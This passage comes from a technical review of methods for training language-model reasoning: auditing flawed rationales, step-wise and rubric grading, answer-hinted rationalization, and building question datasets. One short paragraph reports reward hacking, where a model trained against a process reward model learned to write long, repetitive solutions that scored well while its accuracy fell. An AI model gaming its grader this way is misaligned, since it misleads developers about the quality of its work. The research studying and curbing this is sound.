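Step-by-step human review is slow, so other teams have used language models as judges. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, audited a random sample of 1,000 mathematics solutions. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, audited 2,000 mathematics responses. Kawabata and Sugawara (2024), in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts.

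| Audit | Model that wrote the rationales | Judge | Correct-answer solutions with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Language model that sees the reference answer | 50% |
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Claude | 26% |
| Kawabata and Sugawara | Llama-2 7B | GPT-4, with supporting facts | 81% |

The yes-or-no result is close to what the formula predicts. Llama-2 answered 59% of the StrategyQA questions correctly, but only 19% of those solutions had a valid rationale. That puts p at about 0.11 and g at about 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. GPT-4's verdicts agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own on 100 rationales (a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

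Xie and colleagues' audit fits less well. Qwen3-8B wrote the solutions with its extended reasoning mode off, and the judge marked each step assuming that the earlier ones were correct. Of 388 solutions with a correct answer, 194 contained at least one wrong step. Another 591 solutions had a wrong step and a wrong answer, so about a quarter of all solutions with a wrong step still reached the correct answer. This g of 0.25 is surprisingly high for questions without answer options.

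This must be partly due to how faults are defined, since a single wrong step counts against a solution even if it doesn't change the result. The error rate is lower when counted by step, with 18.2% of the steps in correct-answer solutions being wrong. The judge may also have made mistakes. It passed every step in 18 solutions with wrong answers, which shouldn't happen if sound reasoning always leads to a correct answer.

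### Open questions instead of multiple choice

The easiest remedy is to lower g. In the example at p = 0.4, removing the options from a five-option question would cut the faulty share from 23% to 3% if g fell to 0.02. This doesn't require an expert or a stronger judge, as long as the answer stays short enough for a program to match.

Kawabata and Sugawara provide indirect support. They found that selecting better rationales helped less on DROP, where a model works out an answer from a passage, than on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. They attribute this to how rarely faulty reasoning reaches the correct answer on DROP. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence.

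Removing the options doesn't guarantee a low g, either. One free-form problem in Wang and colleagues' review asks for the last digit of a tower of powers of 24. The model misread the definition and used a much shorter tower, but its answer of 6 was still correct because every even power of 24 ends in 6. The problem has only two plausible answers, since powers of 24 always end in 4 or 6.

Some questions also make no sense without their options, and others then need paragraph-long answers, which a program can't mark. Lu and colleagues did the opposite and turned discarded texts into multiple-choice questions, which gave them an automatic check but let more faulty rationales pass by luck.

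### Grading the steps as well as the answer

A more direct remedy is to check the reasoning. In Mang and colleagues' comparison, human reviewers marked 304 of 859 correct-answer solutions across both models as faulty. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a strong judge, caught 295 of these but also rejected 93 of the 555 sound solutions. Used as a filter, it would have cut the faulty share from 35% to 2% and discarded a sixth of the sound solutions. The human reviewers could consult language models, so the two sets of judgments aren't fully independent. Weaker judges do much worse. In Wang and colleagues' tests, neither GPT-4o nor the open models reliably detected faulty reasoning behind correct answers.

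A smaller grader can still be of some use. Ye and colleagues used a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution. They averaged the scores for each solution and, among the solutions with correct answers, kept the half with the highest averages. This removed 65.88% of the faulty solutions, while discarding half at random would have removed 50%. By this count, the faulty share fell from 26% to about 18%, which is a modest improvement for discarding half the data.

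The scores were used only to choose examples because rewarding the model for high scores made it less accurate. It learned to write long, repetitive solutions that scored well, and its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 47.3%, compared with 49.9% when only answers were rewarded. Using the scores as a filter instead gave 51.7%. A grader with only 1.5 billion parameters did nearly as well.

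The grader itself needs training. Early process reward models learned from human labels on every step. A later method avoids the labels by having a model continue from each step several times and counting how often it reaches the correct answer. But this method still relies on the answer check, so a bad step can score well if the continuations happen to reach the correct answer.

The other approach is to write a rubric for each problem. Mang and colleagues had Gemini write the rubrics and grade sample solutions from 0 to 10, then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate its grades. This model was better at finding faulty solutions that pass the answer check than a process reward model or a similar-sized model given only the list of fault types. Still, 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were faulty.

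They then trained the solver to maximise the rubric grade instead of answer correctness. By Gemini's count, miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. The overall fault rate fell less, partly because the new model's longer solutions left more room for harmless slips. People marked 33% of its solutions with correct answers as faulty, compared with 38% for the model trained on answer correctness. The benefit was clearer in the number of solutions that were both correct and sound, which rose from 251 to 304.

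A single grade for a whole solution still rewards its bad steps along with its good ones. Xie and colleagues therefore assign credit step by step:

1. GPT-5 solves each problem several times. A program separates the correct solutions from the incorrect ones, and GPT-5 compares the two groups to write a rubric of expected steps, common mistakes and optional good ideas.
2. During training, a smaller judge decides whether the student's solution meets each criterion and which step the criterion concerns.
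3. The algorithm adds up the credit for each step and compares it with the credit for the same-numbered step in other attempts at the problem.
4. Each token's advantage is the usual advantage for the answer plus the adjustment for its own step: A = A(answer) + A(step).

On six mathematics benchmarks, this raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy to 72.5%, compared with 69.0% for whole-solution rubric grades and 67.3% for a strong method that rewards answers alone. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, none of its 14 correct solutions contained a wrong step, compared with two of 12 for the whole-solution method. This is only weak evidence that training reduced wrong steps, because the model's four correct solutions before training contained none either.

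The judge can be fairly weak. Replacing it with a 4-billion-parameter model lowered the average only to 71.0%, still above the whole-solution method. Writing the rubrics is more demanding, since it requires a model that can already solve the problem. Mang and colleagues dropped every problem on which Gemini's own answer disagreed with the reference. So both methods help a weak model catch up with a strong one, but neither shows how to grade steps on problems at the limit of the strongest model's ability.

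Xie and colleagues tested their method only on mathematics and code, and they note that steps are harder to separate in open-ended writing. In medicine, clinicians have to check the steps. Whether the faulty rationales that still pass make a trained model less accurate is a separate question.

### Letting the model choose between its own rationales

Kawabata and Sugawara tried to select training examples without a stronger judge. Their method runs a knockout tournament among eight rationales that end in the correct answer. The model that wrote the rationales compares two at a time and picks the more factual and logical one. It repeats each comparison five times, alternating their order, and the majority decides. The winner becomes a training example for a verifier, a model that scores solutions.

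Each verifier had to pick the one solution with a valid rationale from five solutions to a question, so random choice would succeed 20% of the time. On StrategyQA, a verifier with ordinary training, which treats every correct-answer solution as a good example, succeeded 30.1% of the time, and one trained on tournament winners succeeded 39.0% of the time. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the rates were 38.9% and 53.1%. Having the model score each rationale separately worked less well than the tournament, and on StrategyQA it was hardly better than ordinary training.

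So even a weak model can distinguish better rationales from worse ones to some extent. But the verifiers still failed to pick the valid rationale about half the time or more, and they did worse in bigger tournaments. With more rationales and comparisons, the model increasingly picked long rationales over valid ones. The researchers suggest tuning the tournament size on a separate set of questions, but someone has to judge the rationales in that set. For their own evaluation, they used GPT-4 as the judge.

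A tournament picks a winner even when every candidate is faulty. To build a high-quality set for comparison, Kawabata and Sugawara had GPT-4 examine up to 20 solutions to each of 1,603 training questions. It found no valid solution for 285 of them, or 18%. If the chance of a valid solution had been 0.11 on every question, only about 9% of questions would have had none, so the failures must cluster on the hard questions. GPT-4 could reject all 20 solutions and drop the question, whereas the tournament would have put one of them into the training set.

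## What happens when the model is shown the answer before it reasons?

Dropping every question that yields no usable rationale costs a developer the hardest part of the training set. Zelikman and colleagues recovered some of these questions by giving the model the answer. They call this step *rationalization*, and in STaR it runs as follows:

1. Take the questions that the model got wrong in the main loop.
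2. Add the correct answer to each one as a hint, and let the model write a rationale and an answer in the usual style.
3. Keep the rationale if its final answer matches the reference answer.
4. Delete the hint and add the example to the training set, as if the model had solved the question unaided.

The prompt in step 2 contains worked examples with the same kind of hint. One asks where you put your grapes just before checking out and marks "grocery cart" as correct. The rationale is that the answer should be the place where grocery items go before checkout, and that a grocery cart makes the most sense. This is a weak argument, but Rajani and colleagues' workers could also see the answer when they wrote their explanations.

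### The case for a hint

Giving the model the answer as a hint turns questions it failed, which the main loop can't use, into training examples. The model also has the most to learn from these questions.

The best evidence comes from addition, where GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit sums rose from less than 1% to 32% after one round of training with rationalization. The model also improved on numbers of several lengths at once, which it hadn't done without rationalization.

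On questions in ordinary language, rationalization helped with CommonsenseQA but barely helped with GSM8K, even though the GSM8K model trained with rationalization had ten more rounds of training. The gain on CommonsenseQA rose to 9 percentage points when Zelikman and colleagues left the worked examples out of the fine-tuning prompts.

Addition suits hints unusually well because the answer filter still caught most mistakes in the working, although less reliably when the model had the answer. In most subjects, a model can write almost anything and then copy the answer it was given. This pushes g, the chance that a faulty rationale ends with the correct answer, towards 1 in the formula for faulty passes. If g reaches 1, the share of sound rationales after filtering equals p, the share before filtering, so the filter has no effect.

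### A controlled test

STaR's results can't isolate the effect of the hint, because the questions the model got right only with the hint also made the training set larger. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) kept the questions the same and changed only the prompt.

Lee and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, as both teacher and student. The model attempted each mathematics problem twice under each of two prompts. The answer-blind prompt contained only the problem, while the answer-shown prompt also contained the answer and an instruction to write reasoning that arrives at it. They kept the first correct rationale from each prompt and used only the 935 problems that had one from both. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on the answer-blind rationales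 and another on the answer-shown rationales, with identical settings.

| Test | Answer-blind | Answer-shown |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH) | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| Minerva (university science) | 48.7% | 38.5% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% |

Each figure is an average of three training runs. The model scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before this training, so training on its own rationales written without seeing the answer left its score about the same, while training on those written with the answer shown lowered it substantially. The score did not drop on the easiest of MATH's five levels, but it fell by about 20 points on the two hardest.

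Length doesn't explain the loss. Rationales written with the answer shown were about 5,800 characters shorter on average than those written without it, so Lee and colleagues cut each rationale written without the answer to the length of its counterpart and trained another student model on the shortened versions. That student scored 95.0% on MATH-500.

The effect also appears in models other than Qwen3-8B, although its size varies a great deal. Eight reasoning models trained on their own rationales lost between 1.2 and 29.8 points on MATH-500. Qwen3-8B lost 14.8 and 10.2 points when it was trained on answer-shown rationales from two teachers in other model families. Results were least stable for a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on Qwen3-8B's rationales. Its score fell by 16.8 points in one run, rose by 0.2 in another and fell by 4.0 in a third.

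Lee and colleagues also tried programming tasks. The hint was a reference solution, and a rationale counted as correct if its code passed the tests. On MBPP+, a set of short programming exercises, the answer-blind student passed 68.3%, compared with 58.8% for the answer-shown student.

### Why correct rationales can do harm

In the earlier train example, the train leaves at 14:50 and takes 2 hours 25 minutes. A model that has the answer might write, "The train arrives at 17:15. Going back 2 hours 25 minutes from 17:15 gives 14:50, which matches." This method is useless to anyone who doesn't already have the answer. But every statement is true, so the rationale isn't a faulty pass. Even a careful step-by-step grader would find no error, and the checks that catch faulty passes would miss it.

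Lee and colleagues looked for such rationales by recording where the correct answer first appeared. It appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 47.4% of rationales written with the answer shown and 26.6% of those written without it. The second figure is high presumably because the measure counts any mention of the value, and an answer such as 2 often appears early by chance.

The answer-shown student picked up the habit of stating its final answer early. On MATH-500, where neither student had the answers, it did so in 48.7% of its solutions, compared with 36.5% for the answer-blind student. Although it had trained on shorter rationales, it wrote longer solutions, and on 7.4% of the problems it gave no usable answer within the token limit, compared with 0.4% for the other student. On the problems that both finished, it was still 9.5 points less accurate.

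To find out whether early answers were responsible, Lee and colleagues split the answer-shown rationales by whether they gave the answer early, and trained a student on each group. The student trained on the 438 rationales with an early answer scored 64.2%, and the one trained on the other 497 scored 86.2%. The difference wasn't due to the problems, because students trained on answer-blind rationales for the same two groups of problems scored 94.0% and 94.8%.

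They then deleted the line in which the answer first appeared from each of the 438 rationales. This typically removed 1.4% of the text, and it raised the student's score from 64.2% to 88.8%. Most of the remaining reasoning must therefore have been usable. The student seems to have scored lower before mainly because it had learned to state an answer before working one out.

The wording of the prompt mattered more than the presence of the answer. All of the following prompts included it:

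| Instruction | Loss on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Write reasoning that arrives at the answer | 16.2 |
| Derive the answer from scratch and state it only at the end | 4.3 |
| Neutral, labelled "final-check" | 1.3 |
| Neutral, labelled "out-of-band" | 0.7 |

### Two distributions of rationales

The underlying problem is that the teacher writes its rationales with the answer in view, while the student will have to reason without it. An answer-blind teacher samples each rationale r from p(r | x), its distribution over rationales given only the question x. The answer filter discards some of these, but the model can produce all the remaining ones from the question alone. If the same model is the student, it can follow that reasoning on a new question.

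When the teacher is shown the answer y, it samples rationales from a different distribution, q(r | x, y). Some rationales that are common under q rarely occur under p, because they depend on information the student won't have. Training text that doesn't come from the student's own distribution is usually called *off-policy*.

Zelikman and colleagues recognised this in 2022. They suggested that one could treat rationalization as an off-policy estimate of STaR's objective. Such an estimate normally requires a correction, in which each example counts in proportion to how likely the student was to write it unaided:

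∇J = Σ E_q[(p / q) · 1(ŷ = y) · ∇log p(r̂, ŷ | x)]

Here p is the probability of the sampled rationale and answer without the hint, and q is their probability with it. A rationale that opens with the answer to a hard problem has a high q and a tiny p, so its weight should be close to zero, but STaR gives it the same weight as any other example.

Restoring the weight wouldn't help much, however. Hints are meant to produce rationales that the model would seldom find by itself, and the weight would reduce the influence of the good ones along with the bad. Developers have to hope that the new rationales are unlikely because they contain a useful idea the model lacked. The instruction test suggests that they can make this more likely by not asking for a justification. When the prompt didn't ask for one, the model presumably solved the problem much as it would have without the answer.

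This also allows a low-compute test before training. Lee and colleagues measured how much more often each teacher stated the answer early when its prompt included the answer. Across the eight models, this difference correlated with the later loss at r = 0.96. For NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron-8B, they predicted a loss of 17.4 points and observed 17.6. Eight models is a small sample, and the researchers excluded a ninth, Phi-4-reasoning, because both kinds of training broke it.

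### Where the harm is small or absent

The students in the main experiment had similar scores on two multiple-choice tests, with differences within the noise. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer-blind student scored 37.6% and the answer-shown student 40.2%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they scored 54.8% and 54.0%, respectively. Lee and colleagues attribute the similar scores to the fact that such questions require little derivation.

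That is hard to accept for graduate-level physics. Their test setup may also have drawn out little of the model's reasoning, which would hide any damage to it. Their untrained Qwen3-8B scored 41.9% on GPQA-Diamond, whereas Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured 58.1% for the same model in its reasoning mode, and 49.5% after fine-tuning on answer-shown rationales. The 2026 study had no answer-blind student for comparison, so its result doesn't settle the matter either.

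A more important limit is the choice of problems. Qwen3-8B could solve all 935 problems without help, whereas STaR gives hints only for problems the model fails. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a version closer to STaR, which added answer-shown rationales for the failed problems to the answer-blind ones. This mix scored 91.2%, compared with 95.2% for the answer-blind rationales alone. With a weaker model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the drop was 1.5 points. The extra problems didn't make up for the harm from showing the answer, but the harm was far smaller than in the main experiment.

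Two other papers found that answers can help. In *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing*, Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on rationales that DeepSeek V4 wrote for questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options. When DeepSeek V4 chose the wrong option, they gave it its own rationale and the right option, and it continued as though it had just noticed a mistake. Average accuracy was 52.49% with these corrections and 51.61% without them.

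The gain is slight, and it disappeared when the students' reasoning was limited to a shorter length (52.65% against 52.78%). The uncorrected set also contained the rationales that ended in wrong answers, so part of the gain may have come from fixing those. When the teacher saw the answer to every question and wrote an explanation from scratch, the students did worse, which is consistent with Lee and colleagues' results.

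*Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides the stronger counterexample. It uses MuSiQue questions, which require several facts from documents given to the model with the question. Qwen3-8B answered 42.6% correctly after training on rationales it had written without seeing the answers, and 51.0% after STaR-style training with hints. But the hints also made the training set larger. Filtering out rationales with wrong answers left 1,466 questions without hints and 3,671 with them. Fine-tuning on just the answers to all 4,000 questions did better than either, at 56.2%.

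Li and colleagues then developed a method that edits the student's own drafts. If a draft reaches the correct answer, a larger model improves it without being given the answer separately. The larger model is given the answer only for failed drafts, whose reasoning it repairs using the documents. The student trained on these rationales scored 58.4% on MuSiQue and 68.6% on 2Wiki, a similar dataset it had not trained on. Without the repairs to failed drafts, the 2Wiki score was 62.6%.

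It fell much further, to 48.3%, when the larger model had the same access to the answers but wrote new rationales without the student's drafts. This fits the account of two distributions, since an edited draft probably stays closer to what the student would write. The documents must also help, because they give the editor something to check besides the answer.

These results are easier to reconcile after comparing what the answer-shown rationales replaced. In the main experiment by Lee and colleagues, they replaced good answer-blind rationales, and the student did much worse. In the other studies, they mostly replaced wrong rationales or covered questions that would otherwise have been missing, both of which are much easier to improve on.

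### Planning from a skeleton

For many tasks, no good rationale written without seeing the answer is available as an alternative. Peng and colleagues studied this situation using questions that people had asked chatbots on LMArena, a site for comparing models. Qwen3-Max wrote a polished answer to each question, and other models had to supply the missing reasoning.

An obvious precaution is to tell the model to hide the fact that it has the answer. Peng and colleagues tried a prompt that forbids any hint of the solution, and a harsher one that threatens punishment by "the Almighty Ruler". To see whether either worked, they measured how far the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about each next token of a rationale:

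(1/T) Σ [H(p(· | x, r before t)) − H(p(· | x, y, r before t))]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and T is the number of tokens. If the answer makes the next token much easier to predict, the rationale depends heavily on the answer. Multiplied by 100, the score was 2.3 for rationales written without seeing the answer and 31.5 for those written with the answer shown and without either prohibition. Both prohibitions raised the score to about 34.7.

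Peng and colleagues compare this to telling people not to think of a white bear, since a model that must avoid the answer has to keep track of it. The evidence for this explanation is weak. The increase was much smaller when they repeated the analysis with Qwen3-8B, and an earlier version of their measure stopped showing a robust increase after recalibration. Still, the prohibitions clearly didn't solve the problem. Lee and colleagues had more success telling the model to derive the answer first, perhaps because this instruction told it what to do, or because their answers were short numbers.

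Peng and colleagues propose a two-phase alternative. The model first reads the question and answer and writes a skeleton, usually of 6 to 12 steps. Each step has a label, such as "plan", "infer", "evaluate" or "backtrack", and a short description of an operation without its result. For example, the description can be "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". The model then expands the skeleton into a full rationale, with one paragraph per step.

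This lowered the dependence score to 22.8, a clear improvement, but one that removes only about 30% of the gap between answer-shown and answer-blind rationales. The model can still see the answer in the second phase, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their theory limits only what passes through the skeleton.

They also fine-tuned a teacher to write in this format, because models that were only prompted sometimes omitted labels or put results in the skeleton. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B after training on 100,000 examples of each kind. ArenaHard consists of open-ended requests, and MultiChallenge consists of long conversations.

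| Training rationales | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | not reported | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Answer-shown | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Answer-shown, with prohibition | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Skeleton, prompt only | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton, fine-tuned teacher | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

The separate planning phase seems to matter. The fine-tuned version's ArenaHard score dropped from 59.5 to 52.2 when it mixed the skeleton into the rationale instead of finishing the skeleton first.

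The collapse on AIME is harder to interpret. Peng and colleagues blame reasoning that moves too confidently towards an already known answer, and the skeleton recovered about 30% of the loss. But the training questions included little competition mathematics, and the skeleton rationales in the paper's analysis sample averaged only about 350 tokens. Fine-tuning on such short rationales could make a model worse at competition problems whether or not the teacher had the answers.

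### When the finished answer is all there is

Suppose a developer has a thoughtful reply to the brother's letter, written by an experienced counsellor, but no record of her reasoning. A model that sees only the request will almost never write the same reply, so the developer can't keep sampling until one matches, as they could with the answer to a mathematics problem. The developer must either train on the model's own reply or show the model the counsellor's reply and ask for the reasoning behind it.

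In a small comparison on 16,000 questions, Peng and colleagues compared answer-shown rationales with ordinary ones, which a strong model wrote as it answered the question itself. Students trained on the ordinary rationales scored 45.2 on ArenaHard, or 46.7 if the teacher picked the best of three attempts. Students scored 44.0 when trained on plain answer-shown rationales, 48.2 with prompted skeletons and 55.1 with the fine-tuned teacher's skeletons. The methods ranked in the same order with a different teacher and judge.

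So showing the answer seems to do much less harm on open-ended requests than in mathematics, and showing a good one may be worth the risk if the model plans first. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rationales. The finished answers had been refined over several rounds, which could account for some of the advantage. A judge that reads only the final response might also miss a decline in reasoning that checking against an exact answer would reveal.

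A higher score also doesn't show that a rationale matches the counsellor's reasons. If her reply advises a month of silence, a model can always generate reasons for that advice. Other methods search for reasoning that makes a finished text more probable instead of asking for an explanation, but they start from the same incomplete record. In medicine, where a clinician may act on the explanation as well as the answer, invented reasons can do harm even when the answer is right.

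## Where do questions and reference answers come from outside mathematics and code?

Every method described so far starts from a question, and most also need a reference answer. For GSM8K, people wrote 8,500 question-answer pairs by hand. A training set for physics, law or medicine may need hundreds of thousands of pairs, and the people qualified to write them are expensive, so developers mostly have language models extract pairs from existing text or invent new ones. As a result, a model has usually written or edited the reference answers that are later used to grade another model's work.

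### Extracting questions that already have answers

WebInstruct, a very large collection from 2024, draws on the many quizzes, homework forums and old exams on the web. According to *NaturalReasoning* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2025), WebInstruct's developers trained a small classifier on quiz websites and used it to find similar pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They then extracted the question-answer pairs and had language models refine the answers.

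Yuan and colleagues count 13 million questions in WebInstruct, while Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *General-Reasoner*, put it at around 5 million entries. Ma and colleagues found most of it unsuitable for reinforcement learning, because many entries had no answer that one could verify or required no reasoning. They built a stricter set from it:

1. They traced each entry back to its web page and collected the question and answer again. They dropped questions without a clear human-written answer, including those on sites that hide answers behind a membership.
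2. Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro picked out the questions with short, verifiable answers, about a million in all.
3. A second model, Gemini-2.0-Flash, labelled each question by subject, answer type and difficulty. The researchers then removed mathematics below university level, which was overrepresented.
4. Gemini-2.0-Flash attempted every remaining question eight times. The researchers dropped questions on which all eight attempts failed, as probably garbled, and those on which all eight succeeded, as too easy.

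About 230,000 questions remained. Ma and colleagues regard the answers as human-verified, although someone who posts an answer on a forum has written it without necessarily checking it.

The variety seems to help. Ma and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the full set, using a small model to mark the answers, and trained another copy on only the mathematics questions. On SuperGPQA, a test covering 285 graduate disciplines, the full-set model scored 39.5% and the mathematics-only model 35.6%. The full-set model also did better at mathematics, scoring 53.9% against 48.6%, but when they used a 7-billion-parameter model, the mathematics-only version was slightly better at mathematics.

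Fan, Wang and Liu (2025), in *MegaScience*, distrust web answers, because so much web text is now machine-written, and they distrust answers that models write from memory. They used university textbooks instead:

1. They collected 12,800 books as PDF files, leaving out those marked as restricted, and converted them to text.
2. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, read the books in chunks of 4,096 tokens and extracted question-answer pairs by two standards. The strict one required multi-step reasoning and a full solution in the book, and the loose one only a complete question and answer. This produced 945,000 pairs.
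3. Software removed near-duplicates, leaving 768,000.
4. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the pairs with the source text in view. It added missing context to the questions and missing steps to the answers.
5. Llama removed pairs that still referred to something outside the question or contradicted themselves, leaving 729,000.
6. Llama also removed questions that paraphrased one in a standard test, leaving 652,000.

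The rewriting was essential. A model trained on the finished set averaged 58.33% across 14 tests, but when Fan and colleagues skipped the rewriting (step 4), the average fell to 13.15%. On six subject tests, most of them multiple-choice, the model trained without rewriting averaged 20.37%, no better than guessing. It had probably learned to answer badly from the raw pairs, since it is unlikely to have forgotten that much science.

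Fan and colleagues describe their reference answers as truthful because experts wrote the textbooks, but DeepSeek-V3 has since edited the answers, which weakens that argument. The textbooks also didn't solve the shortage of questions outside mathematics. More than 60% of the mathematics chunks contained a usable question, compared with roughly 10% or less in other subjects. Mathematics makes up 65% of the final set, while economics contributes 1,296 questions.

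### Writing new questions from documents

Most writing about a subject isn't laid out as questions and answers. Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, therefore had a language model write new questions from ordinary web pages:

1. The model scores a page for the completeness of the problem it discusses, its difficulty, its technical correctness and the amount of reasoning in it.
2. If the page scores highly for difficulty and reasoning, the model writes a self-contained exam question based on it. The question needn't appear on the page.
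3. The model decides whether the page contains a correct solution. If so, it derives a reference answer from it.
4. Software removes near-duplicates and questions that share a run of 13 words with a standard test.
5. Llama 3.3 70B writes a response to each question, for use in supervised fine-tuning.

Nobody reads the pages, questions or answers at any point. The resulting dataset, NaturalReasoning, has 2.8 million questions, of which 81.7% have a reference answer:

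| Length of reference answer | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| One word | 10.7% |
| 2 to 9 words | 20.0% |
| 10 words or more | 50.9% |
| No reference answer | 18.3% |

Fewer than a third of the questions have an answer short enough for a program to match. Yuan and colleagues say the long answers are typically a brief summary of the page or "useful clues" to the answer. One question with a long answer asks how Bob, who lives outside the United States, could sue a Californian company over a phone app that doesn't work. A lawyer could give Bob excellent advice that shares little with a summary of the web page.

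To test the questions, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on NaturalReasoning, on WebInstruct and on OpenMathInstruct-2, a set of machine-written mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy in percent after training on different numbers of examples:

| Training set | GPQA, 0.5m | GPQA, 1.5m | GPQA, 2.8m | MMLU-Pro, 0.5m | MMLU-Pro, 1.5m | MMLU-Pro, 2.8m |
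|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebInstruct | 29.0 | 25.4 | 26.1 | 29.4 | 35.2 | 37.5 |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | 25.6 | 27.2 | 26.5 | 32.2 | 34.3 | 32.0 |
| NaturalReasoning | 26.6 | 31.8 | 30.1 | 43.5 | 45.4 | 46.7 |

GPQA questions have four options, so a model that guesses scores 25% on average. A model trained on 2.8 million examples from either of the older sets scored barely above that. Training on NaturalReasoning instead led to somewhat higher scores on GPQA and much higher scores on MMLU-Pro.

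However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the questions, because different models wrote the responses in the three datasets. WebInstruct's responses may have been the main problem, since the model trained on them scored only 14.5% on MATH, compared with 55.6% for the model trained on NaturalReasoning. The results are evidence for NaturalReasoning's questions and teacher together, but they are not evidence about its reference answers, because the student imitated Llama's responses whether or not they agreed with the reference.

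Leaked test questions don't appear to explain the advantage either. The search for shared runs of words removed only 0.026% of the items in NaturalReasoning. Fan and colleagues searched a release of 1.1 million of its questions for paraphrases of test questions and found 66,000, or about 6%. Removing them raised the trained model's average score over 14 tests from 57.1% to 57.4%. The same search flagged 164,000 of the 612,000 questions in NVIDIA's Nemotron-Science, and removing those lowered the average by less than half a point.

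Akter and colleagues did use the reference answers, with less success. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on 100,000 NaturalReasoning questions, rewarding exact matches with the reference. The model's score on a set of 500 MATH problems rose from 48.3% to 68.6%, but its MMLU-Pro score fell from 45.0% to 31.3%, and its average over seven tests hardly changed. Exact matching may partly explain these results. Training on a collection of mathematics problems raised the average by 8 points and also improved the MMLU-Pro score, so training on a wider range of questions doesn't necessarily improve a wider range of skills.

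### Writing new questions from old ones

A model can also write questions without a document, using existing questions as a guide. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-Self-Instruct*, started with 893 reasoning questions and proceeded as follows:

1. They show a model two of these seed questions and ask for a new one of similar difficulty. Its answer must be a single value, or something else that a program can verify in one step, such as "yes" or "B".
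2. The model reasons at length while it composes the question, then solves it. Its solution supplies a provisional reference answer.
3. The model answers the finished question several more times, without access to its earlier work.
4. If the most common of these answers differs from the provisional one, the researchers discard the question.

Qwen3-4B wrote 5,000 questions in this way, and 2,926 remained after step 4. Yu and colleagues then trained the base version of the same model on them by reinforcement learning. The trained model averaged 57.2% across three mathematics tests and GPQA-Diamond, compared with 53.0% without the filter and 44.6% after training on the seed questions. A filtered set no larger than the seed set still gave 54.2%, so the gain over the seed questions wasn't only due to having more questions.

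The reasoning before each question also mattered. The average was 49.5% when the model reasoned through only the answers, and 42.7% when it wrote both questions and answers without reasoning.

Step 4 assumes that the model is unlikely to make the same mistake twice. This is reasonable for a long calculation, where a slip can lead to many different wrong answers, but much less so for a question about contract law, where a model that misunderstands a rule will probably misapply it every time. Consistent with this, the filter raised the score on AMC problems from 62.2% to 72.3%, but on GPQA-Diamond, the only test outside mathematics, the score rose only from 44.4% to 45.5%.

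Akter and colleagues relied even more heavily on agreement. For part of their data, they chose broad topics such as physics and biology. One model divided the topics into subtopics, and others wrote multiple-choice questions on each. These questions had no reference answers, so they had DeepSeek-R1 attempt each one several times and took its most common choice as the answer.

None of this helps with requests such as the one about the brother's letter. For open-ended tasks, Yu and colleagues' model writes only the request, and a learned reward model scores the responses.

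### Turning an explanation into a multiple-choice question

Textbooks and forums contain many good explanations that are too long for a program to match. Lu and colleagues keep the explanation but change the task. Their method, Golden Goose, works as follows:

1. GPT-5 reads a question and its solution, chooses several consecutive steps that matter, and replaces them with a gap.
2. GPT-5 writes at least ten wrong alternatives, called *distractors*, that resemble the missing text in style and length.
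3. The student sees the question, the solution with its gap, and the options in random order. It reasons about them and picks one.
4. A program checks whether the student picked the original text.

One of their examples is the chemistry question about why ammonia and copper sulphate produce a dark blue solution. The textbook's solution states that ammonia acts as a weak base and generates hydroxide ions (OH⁻), then gives three equations. GPT-5 removed the first. The remaining two show hydroxide combining with copper to form a solid, and the solid reacting with more ammonia to form the copper-ammonia ion. The student has to choose the missing equation from options such as these:

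| Option | Equation | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A | NH₃ + OH⁻ ⇌ NH₂⁻ + H₂O | Consumes hydroxide, which the next step needs |
| B | NH₃ → NH₄⁺ + e⁻ | Gains a hydrogen atom from nowhere |
| C | NH₃ + H₂O ⇌ NH₄⁺ + OH⁻ | None (the original text) |
| G | NH₃ + H₂O ⇌ NH₄⁺ + O²⁻ | Loses a hydrogen atom |

This exercise is reasonable, but it differs from the one in the textbook. The student can find the answer by counting atoms and noticing that the text mentions hydroxide, without having to explain the dark blue solution, because the equation for the copper-ammonia ion is already on the page.

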